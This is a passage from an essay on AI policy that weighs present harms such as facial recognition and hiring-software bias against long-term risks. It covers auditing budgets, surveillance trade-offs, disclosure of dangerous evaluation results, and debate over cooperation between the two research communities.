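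Limits on biometric surveillance seem to have the clearest benefits for both present and long-term concerns. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a 2019 study by Steven Feldstein, who found AI surveillance in countries ranging from closed autocracies to advanced democracies. Even democracies with strong oversight often failed to protect people's rights.

However, the two concerns support different limits. To prevent wrongful arrests, a city could buy more accurate cameras and require other evidence before an arrest. But more accurate cameras would make a future dictatorship worse, because a new ruler could repeal the rule on arrests in a day and use the cameras to find opponents. Building a network from scratch would take far longer, which might give people time to resist, so the long-term concern favours a ban on building one at all. If the members of a coalition against the network had never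 discussed their reasons for opposing it, an offer of more accurate cameras might split them.

### Where the concerns compete

An agency with a fixed budget has to choose between present and long-term concerns, even though the evidence that long-term concerns have drained money from work on present harms is weak. Suppose checking one leading AI model takes ten auditors six months, and checking a piece of hiring software takes two auditors one month. In the time it takes to check one model, the same auditors could do 30 checks of hiring software. More money would help eventually, but few people can check leading AI models, and AI companies can pay them more than the agency can. Sætra and Danaher recommend effort in proportion to each risk, which is reasonable but doesn't settle how many hiring checks the agency should give up to check one model.

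Safeguards against one harm can also make another worse. To stop someone from using a chatbot to design a pathogen, a company might record and scan every conversation, which is a form of mass surveillance. A government could later demand the records. Kasirzadeh suggests central control for decisive risks, like the rules on nuclear weapons, and many separate monitoring bodies for accumulative ones. Governments could have both, but strict central control might leave only a few approved companies able to build advanced AI. That would worsen the concentration of wealth and power that worries many people now.

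Secrecy is perhaps the hardest conflict. People who investigate discrimination usually want companies to publish as much as possible, so that journalists, courts and the people affected can check it. But a full report on how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help a criminal do the same. Publishing the result and showing the method only to vetted experts is a sensible compromise, but everyone else must still trust whoever does the vetting, and a company could call evidence dangerous when it is only embarrassing. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish it, but nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a pathogen that quickly.

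### Whose unity?

Some critics distrust these calls for cooperation. Emily Bender has said that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, because they arrived late and ignored years of earlier work. On this view, "unity" would let the richer and better-connected side set the agenda and borrow the other's credibility. Even a shared risk grid isn't neutral, since someone has to decide how much a wrongful arrest counts and which risks the public should tolerate. Sætra and Danaher accept that choosing which risks to assess can be a political act, and they doubt that the harshest critics would fill in a grid at all.

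Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that people can use the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing what they do. They argue that merging the communities might not be desirable, because separate groups can pursue different ideas, and they recommend cooperation on particular problems instead. Stix and Maas likewise don't want the communities to merge or ignore their differences.

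This reply is convincing when the shared goal is specific. Two groups can support a ban on live facial recognition while criticising each other in public, and each can check whether the final law contains the ban. The reply is less convincing for a joint institute or an audit agency, which has to choose its priorities every year, often under the influence of its funders. Open budgets and seats for both camps would help. But many of the people police cameras misidentify belong to neither camp, so even a fair agreement between researchers could leave them out.
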